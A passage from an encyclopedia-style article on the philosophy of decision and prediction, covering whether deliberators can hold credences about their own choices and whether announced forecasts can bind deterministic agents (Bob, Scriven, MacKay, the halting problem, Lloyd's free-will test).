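Under Pereboom's openness condition, a woman weighing a job offer must not be certain that she will accept it, but she may think it 70% likely. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold the stricter view that people should not assign any probability to an action while they are deciding whether to do it. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

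An option-credence is the probability, or degree of confidence, that a deliberating agent assigns to performing one of her own options. If deliberators should not have option-credences, the woman has to give up her 70% estimate when she starts to deliberate, however well she knows herself.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among options does not assign any of them a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that she does not assign them probabilities at all. The weak thesis has many supporters and is close to the epistemic openness that Kapitan and Pereboom require. Some theorists apply a similar rule to programs, which must not prove what they will output before they choose it. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Spohn and Levi.

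Both theses concern unconditional probabilities. Even on the strong thesis, the woman can think she is 90% likely to accept *if* the firm raises the salary.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) objects that Rabinowicz's weak thesis is false as it stands. His first counterexample, which he admits is a quibble, is that the woman can be certain that she will either accept or decline. His second point is that something with a probability of zero can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability one, yet a sequence that never settles there remains possible. Someone with infinitely many equally likely options would likewise have to give each a probability of zero while still regarding each as possible. Levi's own weak thesis therefore requires only that every option be a "serious possibility", meaning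 that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out, though the difference hardly matters for a choice between two jobs.

### Betting on one's own choice

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from the way decision theorists measure credences. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets she is willing to make. Suppose she is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the payout, 90/200, so her credence in rain is 0.45. For small sums, the rate should not depend on the size of the bet, so she should also be willing to pay $9 for a bet that pays $20 if it rains.

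A bet on an agent's own choice can change what she chooses. Suppose option A is worth 10 to her and option B is worth 7, and someone offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she does B. Taking the bet and doing B would give her 7 + 5 − 1 = 11, which is better than 10, so she takes the bet and does B. If the bet instead costs 0.1 and pays 0.5, taking it and doing B would give her only 7.4, so she declines it and does A.

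Both bets have a price-to-payout ratio of 0.2, but she accepts one and declines the other because her answers depend on whether the net gain is more than 3, the amount by which A is better than B. They do not measure how likely she thinks she is to do B. A credence in B of exactly 0.2 would make her indifferent to both bets, and so could explain these two answers. But she would also accept a bet on B that costs 96 and pays 100, since it too brings a net gain of 4, and accepting that bet would indicate a credence of at least 0.96.

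Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why Ramsey's method of measuring belief through bets fails when a deliberator bets on her own action. She cannot control the rain, so the price she will pay for a bet on rain reveals how confident she is that it will rain. But she can win a bet that she will perform an action B by doing B. The bet adds a reward to one of her options, so her response to it shows only which rewards she prefers.

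In Levi's version of the argument, the agent chooses a bet and an action together. Suppose a bet on A pays 5. If she does A, buying the bet for less than 5 leaves her with more than the 10 she would get from A alone, and buying it for exactly 5 leaves her no worse off. So she should be willing to pay up to 5, which makes her betting rate for A equal to 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer one of her options.

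The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice. Principles of rational choice are supposed to determine which of her available options an agent should reject, but there would never be any to reject. Levi calls such principles vacuous. To avoid this result, he concludes that a deliberator should not have option-credences.

### Whether a credence needs a betting rate

Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that betting on an action is not the same as deciding to do it. If the agent pays 1 for the first bet and then does A after all, she ends up with 9. She will be sure of avoiding this only if she is certain she will act rationally. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is best, then she already knows what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

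Rabinowicz shows how to repair the argument. Suppose she merely thinks it likely that she would do B if she bet on it. Then the offer of the bet raises her credence in B, because it gives her a new reason to do B, so we cannot infer her earlier credence from her response. Few people want to conclude that she also cannot have a credence about whether she will go running next Sunday, even though a bet on that would give her a reason to run. The argument need not imply this, because we can imagine a bet about Sunday that she forgets as soon as she has made it. She has no time to forget if she has to choose the bet and the action at the same moment.

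Rabinowicz therefore concedes that a deliberator has no betting rates for her options, but he concludes that she may still have credences about them that ordinary bets cannot measure. The causal decision theorist James Joyce takes the same view. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he writes that the betting problem does not show that such credences are incoherent, "only that they are difficult to measure".

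Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an agent's credence in her own action, B. The agent commits herself to either buying or selling a bet on B, whichever the other party demands, without any idea which it will be. The commitment therefore gives her no extra reason to do B or to avoid it. Suppose the bet costs 1 and pays 5, and her credence in B is 0.3. Buying the bet is then worth 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, and selling it is worth −0.5. If she judges the commitment by the worse of these two figures, she will refuse it. She will accept only if her credence is exactly 0.2, when both figures are zero. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what the other party will demand. Under other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, she would refuse even at 0.2.

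Against Levi's version, Rabinowicz argues that willingness to do two things together does not show willingness to do either one alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Similarly, the agent may be willing to bet on A *and* do A, but unwilling to pay the full 5 for the bet if she might not do A.

In his 2007 rejoinder, Levi answers that this doubt does not apply to the case he described. If "take the bet and do A" is one of the agent's options, she must believe that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she is considering only the bet, and doing A is not up to her at that moment, she can have a credence about A. But then she isn't deliberating about A, so there is no deliberation to crowd out the prediction.

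Levi also denies that he ever called option-credences incoherent. He says an agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". So he and Rabinowicz largely agree about the bets, but still disagree about whether there is any point in having a credence that cannot guide a bet.

### Whether option-credences have a use

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the option they like best, however probable it is, so the probabilities of options have no role in the decision. The formulas for expected value support him, because neither the causal nor the evidential formula multiplies anything by the probability that the agent will do A. The evidential formula does divide by P(A) to get P(S | A), but a change in P(A) normally cancels out. If P(A) is 0.2 and P(S and A) is 0.1, then P(S | A) is 0.5. If the agent becomes more confident that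 she will do A, and the two figures rise to 0.6 and 0.3, P(S | A) is still 0.5.

Joyce agrees that option-credences should play no part in calculating expected value. He thinks "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always a fallacy. But he sees no need to ban option-credences to prevent it, because an agent can have them without using them to evaluate her options. He also thinks they are needed to explain how decisions cause actions. The woman can regard accepting the job as under her control only if she believes that deciding to accept would lead her to accept. Joyce argues that if she has probabilities for her decisions, and links her decisions to her actions in this way, she must also have probabilities for the actions.

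Rabinowicz adds a practical argument. Suppose that last night the woman estimated from her past behaviour that she was 70% likely to accept. Beginning to deliberate this morning gives her no new evidence about what she will do, so she has no reason to give up the estimate unless it does some harm. It might even save her effort by letting her spend little time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

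Option-credences can also affect a decision indirectly. In the case called Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to another city, and Death, who is good at predicting people's choices, is waiting where he predicts the man will be. As the man becomes more confident that he will flee, he becomes more confident that Death is in the other city, so staying looks better; likewise, fleeing looks better as he becomes more confident that he will stay. Rabinowicz argues that option-credences explain this instability. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate and would be entirely inadequate as one.

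The strong thesis also rules out credences about events that depend probabilistically on the agent's choice, because such a credence commits her to an option-credence. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The probability that she takes only that box must then be (p − 0.01) / 0.98. If she thinks the box is 30% likely to be full, she must think she is about 30% likely to take only that box. The strong thesis therefore forbids her to have any value for p. This doesn't affect causal decision theory's verdict in Newcomb's problem, which is the same for every value of p, but it is more serious in Death in Damascus, where the best option depends on how likely Death is to be in each city.

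Evidential decision theory seems to face a worse problem, because the usual definition of P(S | A) is meaningless if P(A) does not exist. Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, so that the agent can know how likely each outcome is given each act without knowing how likely the acts are. Levi accepts this kind of theory, but points out that people usually describe Newcomb's predictor by how likely each choice is given each forecast. To work out how likely each forecast is given each choice, the agent also needs unconditional probabilities for the forecasts, and the two together imply option-credences. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. This objection does not apply if the problem directly states how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and about people who take two.

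### Gaps in a deliberator's credences

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, sorts the arguments for the thesis into those from agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and rejects all four kinds. He also argues that the thesis has unacceptable consequences. It implies that whenever people deliberate rationally, there are propositions to which they cannot rationally assign a credence. He argues that these gaps would threaten several foundations of Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of rational credence, including the ratio definition of conditional probability and the rule for updating on evidence.

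*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several of Hájek's examples. In one, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will be worried. Hájek also objects that an agent has more evidence about her choice than onlookers do, because she knows her own wishes and intentions as well as most of what they know about her. It would be odd if they could assign a probability to her choice and she could not. This counts against the argument from agency, on which controlling an action prevents the agent from predicting it.

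Liu and Price reply that gaps in credence are common and harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who until lunchtime was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would mislead his superiors, because she is between credences. Anyone who needs time to update beliefs will have gaps like this.

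The comparison shows that a gap need not be a disaster, but it does not explain why deliberation should produce one. Marple suspends her old credence because she has new evidence about the butler, whereas the woman with the job offer, as Rabinowicz pointed out, has no new evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price recognise this difference and offer a further explanation.

### Liu and Price's reconciliation

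Their explanation comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks a man whether he believes it is raining, he normally thinks about the weather instead of examining his own mind. Moran calls the question transparent because the man answers it by answering a question about the world. The question of what he will do now is transparent in the same way. He answers it by considering what he has reason to do, and he comes to know what he will do by deciding.

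Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The proprietor asks him whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. The first question calls for a decision, and while he is making it, the second seems only to repeat the first. They argue that the crowding-out thesis is right insofar as people do not treat their own choice as something to discover from evidence while they are deliberating.

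Liu and Price think much of the remaining dispute is about words. The guest might have a phone that predicts his breakfast order from his past behaviour. If the guest and phone together count as one agent, that agent has an option-credence while deciding. But if an agent is only whatever takes responsibility for the decision, the phone is not part of it. Similarly, one could keep a record of yesterday's 70% estimate and still call it a credence, even though it no longer guides the decision.

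Liu and Price diagnose Joyce's disagreement with Levi in the same way. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. He thinks deciding involves forming a self-fulfilling belief about what one is deciding. Ramsey and Levi think that an intention isn't a belief, and that the agent forms beliefs about the action only after forming the intention. Both sides therefore agree that deciding isn't a matter of following prior evidence, and Liu and Price conclude that Joyce in effect accepts the thesis.

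In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that it is not rational to consider evidence or predictions about what one is likely to do while deliberating about what to do. This rule does not require any gaps. The woman could keep her 70% estimate and use it to decide whether to start looking at flats near the new office, as long as she does not treat it as a reason for or against accepting. Joyce could accept the rule, since it forbids only the reasoning he already calls a fallacy.

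But if the thesis means only this, it is much weaker than the one Levi and Spohn defended. Under theirs, she also could not use the estimate to plan ahead, and whether she may do that is more than a question of terminology.

### Three kinds of epistemic freedom

The claim that Joyce and Levi agree faces another difficulty. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) compares theories of epistemic freedom, on which people appear free while deliberating because their evidence does not compel any particular decision. Fernandes argues that these theories fall into three kinds, and criticises Price for treating them as versions of one idea.

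Her example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. According to David Velleman, Tamsin's decision is a belief about what she will do. She wants to know what she is doing as she does it, so believing she will go to bed gives her an extra motive to go, just as believing she will stay up would give her an extra motive to stay up. Velleman argues that she is justified in forming either belief because either would make itself true.

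Joyce and Jenann Ismael identify a decision with a belief about that decision. When Tamsin comes to believe, while deliberating, that she is deciding to go to bed, that belief is her decision. They compare this to promising, where saying "I promise" makes it true that the speaker has promised. Levi and Kapitan do not identify decisions with beliefs. On the account Fernandes builds from their work, Tamsin appears free partly because she doesn't know what she will decide.

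| | What a decision is | Why both options seem open | Can she deliberate if she is already certain what she will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman | A belief about her action that helps cause it | Either belief would come true if she formed it | Yes |
| Joyce and Ismael | A belief about her decision that is the decision | Either belief would be true once she formed it | Yes |
| Levi and Kapitan | Not a belief, though it leads to one | Her beliefs leave open what she will decide | No |

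The last column shows a real disagreement about the weak thesis. Joyce thinks an agent can be certain how she will decide and still have other options available, and Levi denies this. Liu and Price may be right that Joyce and Levi both separate deciding from following evidence, but that does not settle whether an agent who is certain what she will decide can still deliberate.

Fernandes rejects the first two accounts. Her main objection is that a belief isn't justified merely because it would be true once formed. Tamsin's son Carlo knows that he will get any reasonable present he expects from Santa, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. But until he has evidence that he will get a toy bear, he isn't justified in believing that he will. Similarly, knowing that the belief "I will stay up" would come true if she formed it doesn't give Tamsin evidence that she will stay up.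 Velleman's account would even justify her in believing that she will stay up when she already has conclusive evidence that she will go to bed.

She also argues that the first two accounts assume what they are meant to explain. Raamy, for example, knows he is so stubborn that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. But he is too frightened to form that belief, so swimming there does not seem to him like something he is free to choose. To exclude such cases, Velleman would have to add that the agent seems able to form the belief, and seeming able to form it already amounts to seeming free to decide.

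Fernandes prefers a modest account based on ignorance, which requires only that each option be a serious possibility for the agent. She sees no reason to forbid option-credences, because people can base them on evidence or on how committed they feel, and can use them to make further plans while a decision is still open. She accepts Levi's weak thesis but rejects his strong one.

### The friend who expects to gamble

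There is often something wrong with people who predict what they will do instead of deciding, which may seem puzzling if option-credences are harmless. In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money. When asked what he will do with it, the friend says he will probably gamble it away at the track, though he agrees that saving it or repairing his house would be better. He says he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

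White thinks the friend is failing to take responsibility for his actions, because he speculates about what he will do when it is up to him to decide. But the fault need not lie in his credence. Suppose he makes the same prediction and therefore asks his sister to look after the money. He is just as confident that he would otherwise gamble it away, but now he is using the prediction to try to prevent that.

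White accepts that the probability of choosing an option gives no reason for or against choosing it. Suppose you think you will probably decide to stay in bed, and you take this as a reason to get up. If the reason convinces you, you will no longer think you will probably stay in bed, so you no longer have that reason. But this argument covers only the decision you are making now, and you can still take your later choices into account. If you usually end up saying something cruel when you telephone your mother, you may have good reason to email her on Mother's Day instead.

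Berislav Marušić objects to this kind of reasoning as "epistemic evasion," in which people use evidence, instead of their reasons for acting, to settle what they will do in a matter that is up to them. White replies that the person who sends the email doubts only that a resolution she makes now would last until the end of the call, and does not deny that she would be responsible for what she said on the telephone.

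People can still use self-prediction as an excuse. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. White argues that an expected failure can justify a second-best action only if the reasons for that action do not conflict with doing what would be best. Emailing the mother instead of telephoning meets this condition, because the purpose is to spare her feelings, which is also a reason to telephone and be kind. Pierre's action does not, because he wants popularity, and his duty to his friend already outweighed that. By the same test, the man with the windfall may put his money out of reach because he expects to gamble it away, but he may not bet it all today just because he expects to lose it eventually.

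### What other people can predict

The strong thesis applies only to the deliberator, and only to the choice she is currently making. According to Levi, she can predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. Her husband can think it 70% likely that she will accept the job and can bet on it, since the bet does not make the decision his. Rabinowicz cites Kant's remark that someone with enough insight into a man's character and circumstances could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still say that the man is free.

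The strong thesis therefore does not support the idea that choices are undetermined or that Newcomb's predictor is impossible. If the woman has no credence about whether she will accept, that is because she is the one deciding, not because the causes of her decision are incomplete. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes the crowding-out thesis from the claim that an outsider with full information about an agent who does not decide at random may not always be able to predict her choice. That claim needs a separate argument, and prediction is hardest when the agent hears the forecast before she acts.

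## Whether a deterministic agent can be told what it will do

If determinism is true, the past already settles whether the woman with the job offer will accept it, so it seems that someone who knew enough could tell her today what she will do tomorrow. But telling her gives her something new to react to. If told she will accept, she might decline just to prove the forecaster wrong. Since the 1960s, several philosophers and physicists have argued that this possibility shows something important about choice in a deterministic world. Their critics reply that it shows only a limit on what a forecaster can announce.

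### Bob and the prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell presents the problem as a puzzle. Researchers have built a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. A new subject, Bob, defies predictions. If he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that they think it is less likely, he does. The machine is still 99% accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its forecasts. The researchers then ask it what he will do after seeing its answer.

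Bob is a counterpredictive agent, meaning that he does the opposite of whatever anyone tells him he will do. Askell derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

1. **Prediction.** There is a process, f, that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
2. **Rebellion.** There is a process, g, that takes in a forecast of its own behaviour and always behaves differently.
3. **Co-implementation.** The two processes run together successfully, with f supplying the forecast that g takes in.

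Suppose f forecasts that g will press a button. The first assumption implies that g presses it, and the second implies that g does not. If f forecasts that g will not press the button, the two assumptions again give opposite results. So the three assumptions cannot all be true. The derivation uses no premise about chance or human beings, and g can be fully deterministic.

Askell compares the puzzle with the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather. Most people conclude that he could not succeed, which amounts to giving up Rebellion. Bob, however, only has to read a forecast and do something else. Askell allows that Bob might be unable to rebel against his own forecasts, if he can't help forming an accurate one between intending to act and acting. She finds it much less plausible that he couldn't rebel against someone else's.

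One could instead give up Co-implementation and suppose that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense whenever the researchers try the experiment. But there is often no independent reason to think that a predictor and a rebel could never meet. Askell is therefore willing to give up Prediction. She thinks there may be situations in which agents like Bob can't be predicted, even with full information and even if they don't decide at random. She doubts that this should worry anyone much, because the difficult cases are those in which the prediction affects the behavior being predicted.

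Her conclusion needs a further restriction. Suppose a second researcher reads the machine's forecast before Bob does, sees that it gives an 80% probability that he will leave the room, and writes "Bob will stay" on a note that she hides in her pocket. The note is correct, but a forecast cannot both reach Bob and come true.

### The same step in a program

A program can do what Bob does in two lines. Suppose somebody claims to have written a function, `predict`, that takes in any program that prints 0 or 1 and returns the number it will print:

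```
forecast = predict(this_program)
print(1 - forecast)
```

The program prints 0 if `predict` returns 1, and prints 1 if `predict` returns 0. If `predict` tries to find the answer by running the program, it never finishes, because the program's first line calls `predict` again, which runs the program again, and so on. So `predict` either returns a wrong answer about this program or never returns.

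Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The argument uses an imaginary table with a row and a column for every program. Each cell contains a forecast of what the row's program will print when given the text of the column's program, so the diagonal cells contain the forecasts for programs given their own text. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, construct a program that reads the text of any program, finds that program's diagonal cell and prints the opposite of the forecast there. When given its own text, it prints the opposite of what the table forecasts it will print.

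Alan Turing used the same step in the 1930s to show that the halting problem has no general solution. No program can always determine correctly whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If such a program existed, one could use it to write a second program that runs forever when the answer about it is "stops" and stops when the answer is "runs forever". Askell points out that giving up Rebellion cannot save the halting program, because if the halting program is computable, so is the rebel that uses it.

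The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program is unpredictable. Even the two-line rebel is predictable. If `predict` stops after a million steps and returns 0, the rebel prints 1, and a forecaster can find this out by running the rebel for slightly more than a million steps.

A machine that only has to predict Bob can succeed by hiding its forecast from him. Hiding the forecast doesn't help a universal halting program, because anyone can copy its code into a program that computes the forecast and then does the opposite. The halting theorem doesn't rule out a machine that predicts just one agent, but such a machine still fails if the agent is counterpredictive and the machine has to show it the forecast.

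Nayakar and Srikanth go much further, arguing that free will is uncomputable and must come from an "extra-physical" part of the agent. Their construction does not support this, because the rebel is an ordinary program that does very little beyond calling the predictor. No program can compute the correct forecast for *every* agent, even if each agent is a simple program.

### Announced forecasts that come true

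Most people are not like Bob, and many forecasts come true after the people concerned have heard them. If the forecast is a plain yes or no, a deterministic agent can respond in only four ways:

| Agent | Hears "you will" | Hears "you will not" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on acting | Acts | Acts | "You will" |
| Set against acting | Does not act | Does not act | "You will not" |
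| Compliant | Acts | Does not act | Either |
| Counterpredictive | Does not act | Acts | None |

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) express the general condition that a correct forecast must meet as P = f(P), where P is the announced forecast and f(P) is what the agent does after hearing it. They discuss Alvin Goldman's suggestion that someone in a deterministic world might read a book that correctly tells the whole story of his life. Every passage that affected him as he read it would have to satisfy the equation. Rummens and Cuypers think such a book is possible but would be a quirky exception.

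Forecasts can also be probabilities. Suppose a city announces every morning the probability p that a commuter will take the bridge instead of the tunnel. Commuters dislike crowds, so the actual probability falls as the announced one rises, and equals 0.9 − 0.6p. If the city announces 0, 90% of commuters take the bridge, and if it announces 1, only 30% do. The forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from announcing it:

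p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

If the city announces 56.25%, then 56.25% of commuters take the bridge, although all of them have heard the forecast.

None of the commuters has to choose at random. Suppose that, of 10,000 commuters, 3,000 always take the bridge and 1,000 never do. Each of the other 6,000 takes it only if the forecast is below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecast is 0.5625, 2,625 of the 6,000 have a higher limit and take the bridge, so the total is 5,625, as forecast. Each of the 6,000 behaves like Bob, but because their limits differ, the total changes gradually with the forecast.

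Bob is certain to act if the announced probability is below 0.5 and certain not to act if it is 0.5 or more. No announced forecast can be correct, because it would have to be 0 or 1, but announcing 0 makes him act and announcing 1 stops him. If his response changed continuously instead of making this jump, at least one forecast would be self-consistent, because an unbroken curve from p = 0 to p = 1 must somewhere meet the line on which the response equals the forecast.

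Herbert Simon showed that pollsters can, under some conditions, publish correct forecasts that allow for their own influence on voters. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replied that voters' response to a forecast may change abruptly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, but 5% of voters will desert him if a forecast shows him winning. A forecast above 50% gives him 47%, and any other forecast gives him 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% would desert him, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

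A rebel cannot defeat every combination of forecasts either. If one machine tells Bob that he will leave the room and another tells him that he will stay, one of them will be right. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions.

### Whether a forecast is true for the person deciding

In a 1960 paper on the logical indeterminacy of a free choice, Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice would still be open in one sense even if their brain were deterministic. Suppose scientists calculate from the state of a woman's brain that she will accept a job. If they tell her, processing the message changes the brain state they based the prediction on. According to Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, MacKay held that we can never rule out that this change will invalidate the prediction.

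MacKay concluded that the scientists' forecast isn't objectively true, because it can't become true for her as well as for them. He called her choice logically indeterminate until she makes it. On his view, she isn't ignorant of what she will do, because no fact about it yet holds for both her and the scientists.

Fink replies that the scientists could include the effect of their message in the calculation, as the city does with its bridge forecast. If she would still accept after hearing "you will accept", they can tell her so and be right. Fink admits that his confidence in such calculations is a fallible intuition. The scientists have no solution in Bob's case, but MacKay's claim was about everyone who decides.

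Rummens and Cuypers object to MacKay's standard of truth, which requires a true forecast to remain correct whether or not the agent hears or believes it. By that standard, they argue, no statement about a future human action is true. It is more natural to read the scientists' forecast as a conditional claim that she will accept provided nobody tells her. If nobody tells her and she accepts, the scientists were right. MacKay's argument supports only the weaker point that she can't simply adopt a forecast that was calculated on the assumption that she wouldn't hear it.

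### Forecasts that the agent works out alone

Since forecasters can usually keep quiet, Scriven wanted a stronger result. He noticed that people can learn of a forecast even if no one announces it. When an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver learns that the agent expects another accident, and may start to drive more carefully.

Scriven then imagined someone who wants above all to falsify the predictor's forecast. She has all the predictor's data and enough computing power to work out what it implies. If the data implied that she would choose the left-hand option, she would calculate this and choose another, making the forecast false. Scriven inferred that keeping the prediction secret would not help the predictor, because the data cannot yield a correct prediction in the first place.

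Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that this argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the rebel can finish their calculations. The predictor has to allow for everything the rebel calculates, including her reconstruction of his work, and she has to follow everything he calculates to reconstruct it. If each needs to carry out more steps than the other, they can't both finish. If only he finishes, she never learns the forecast and he can be right, but if he doesn't finish, he can only guess.

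So for any predictor there could be a rebel who defeats it, but for any rebel there could also be a predictor who gets her right. Scriven needed a single rebel whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson also considered a rebel who can calculate for as long as she likes. If the predictor has no time limit either, both might calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

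Announcing the forecast removes this difficulty, since the rebel no longer has to calculate it. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to print 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time, and the agent reads the number before choosing. The agent then chooses the other number, so the predictor fails even with unlimited computing power. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. Anyone who understands the set-up can then work out that it will print 0 and the agent will choose 1. Printing 1 would also fail, because the agent would then choose 0.

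This case also shows an error in Scriven's inference. A complete description of the world and its laws implies that the agent will choose 1, and an observer outside the world could deduce this without affecting anything. But the predictor is inside the world, and the number it prints helps cause the agent's choice. The starting state fixes both the printed number P and the action A, but nothing guarantees that they will be equal. Scriven's view that determinism ensures only that someone could explain the choice afterwards is more defensible.

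### How much effort a forecast takes

Real agents have deadlines. If silence at the deadline counts as "no", running a program until then always reveals its decision, so the halting problem no longer applies. The physicist Seth Lloyd therefore adds a second theorem in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), showing that any general method for working out what deciders will decide within T steps must sometimes take more than T steps. If the method always finished within T steps, a program could apply it to itself and give the opposite of the predicted answer within the same limit.

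Lloyd uses the two theorems to explain why people feel free. No decider can know in general what she will decide without going through a process at least as involved as the deciding itself. He proposes a test consisting of four questions that deciders put to themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
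4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat is a decider in Lloyd's sense but is too simple to model itself. He thinks a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to apps. He adds that passing the test does not require consciousness.

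The second theorem proves less than Lloyd uses it to show. It proves only that general methods must *sometimes* take longer than the decider, so particular cases may have shortcuts. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time and prints "yes" if the total is even. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can find the total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. Lloyd's own lunches are another example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

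The theorem is also about the number of computational steps, not how long they take, so it doesn't rule out the computer Lloyd himself imagines, which simulates a brain faster than the brain works and reaches its decision first. Lloyd also says that anyone who answers yes to all four of his questions is lying, but the theorems only show that a decider cannot predict *all* its decisions. If he had paid attention to his own habits, he could truthfully have answered the fourth question by saying that he could predict his lunch.

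### Predictors inside the world

The philosopher Jenann Ismael revived Scriven's argument in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016). She imagines a forecaster who claims to know all the laws and initial conditions of the universe, predicts a person's voluntary action, and tells him the prediction in advance. The person can adopt a policy of doing the opposite, and most people would say that nothing prevents him from following it. Ismael argues that this freedom is compatible with deterministic laws.

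In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Jenann Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device that does the opposite of what is forecast. Such a device is easy to build. In a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, she argued that no Laplacean intelligence could exist inside the world, whatever the correct theory of physics is.

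The contradiction arises only if the intelligence gives the device its forecast, so the device alone doesn't rule out an intelligence that keeps its forecast to itself. To rule that out too, Ismael needs another reason, such as a limit on how much information any part of the world can hold about the whole.

Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, explains Ismael's point by treating knowledge as physical. A person who knows a forecast is in a different physical state from one who doesn't, and the difference can affect what she does. Rovelli argues that if she is free to undermine a forecast, the forecast was unreliable. He infers that in a deterministic world her knowledge must be incomplete, and that the future is "necessarily unpredictable" from what she knows while deliberating. He calls the future open in this sense, although the past determines it.

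But a forecast can be reliable even when people are free to undermine it. Any of the 6,000 commuters could change their mind about the bridge, but the city's forecast is still correct if none of them wants to. The woman with the job offer may learn that she will accept, find that she still likes the job, and accept it. Rovelli's argument shows that a forecast can affect her decision once she knows it, but not that every forecast she could know is wrong.

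### What kind of freedom from prediction this is

The argument does not apply to forecasts hidden from the agent. The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box, so the argument gives no reason to think the predictor must ever be wrong. If the box were transparent, she could make the predictor wrong every time by taking both boxes when she saw the million and only the empty box when she did not.

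Programs with a time limit, such as the chess program, also remain predictable, since anyone can run them in advance. This is true even of a program that reads a forecast of its output and prints the opposite. A forecaster can run it on each possible forecast and see that it prints 0 when given 1 and 1 when given 0. She then knows how it will respond to any forecast, but any forecast she gives it will be wrong.

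An object can make any forecast it is shown false without choosing anything. A lamp could be wired to a sensor that reads a card, so that the lamp stays off if the card reads "on" and lights up if it reads "off". Nobody could show the sensor a correct forecast, however much physics they knew, but the lamp would not be weighing options or acting for reasons.

Rummens and Cuypers accordingly conclude that unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom, and they think it isn't necessary either. If someone correctly predicts that a man will help his neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and the man sees no good reason not to help, the prediction does not make him any less free.

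Bob may be less free than this man. Bob's rule and the lamp's wiring allow them only to defy a forecast, so anyone who understands Bob can get him to leave the room by telling him that he will stay. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the forecasts they hear, even in a deterministic world. The woman with the job offer can hear that she will accept, ask herself whether accepting is still a good idea, and then fulfil or defy the forecast depending on her answer.

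Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses the paradox to refute "scientific determinism", a scenario in which free will could not exist. The paradox does show that a predictor inside the world could not always announce the future correctly, but determinism does not imply that it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people are alarmed by the thought that physical necessity moves them like marionettes, whether or not anyone can predict the movements.

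The argument establishes a real but conditional freedom. If an agent learns of a forecast of her action in time to do the opposite, and is able and disposed to do so, then no forecaster can give her a correct forecast. The forecaster may still know what she will do, and the past may still determine it.

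## What makes a deterministic computation a choice

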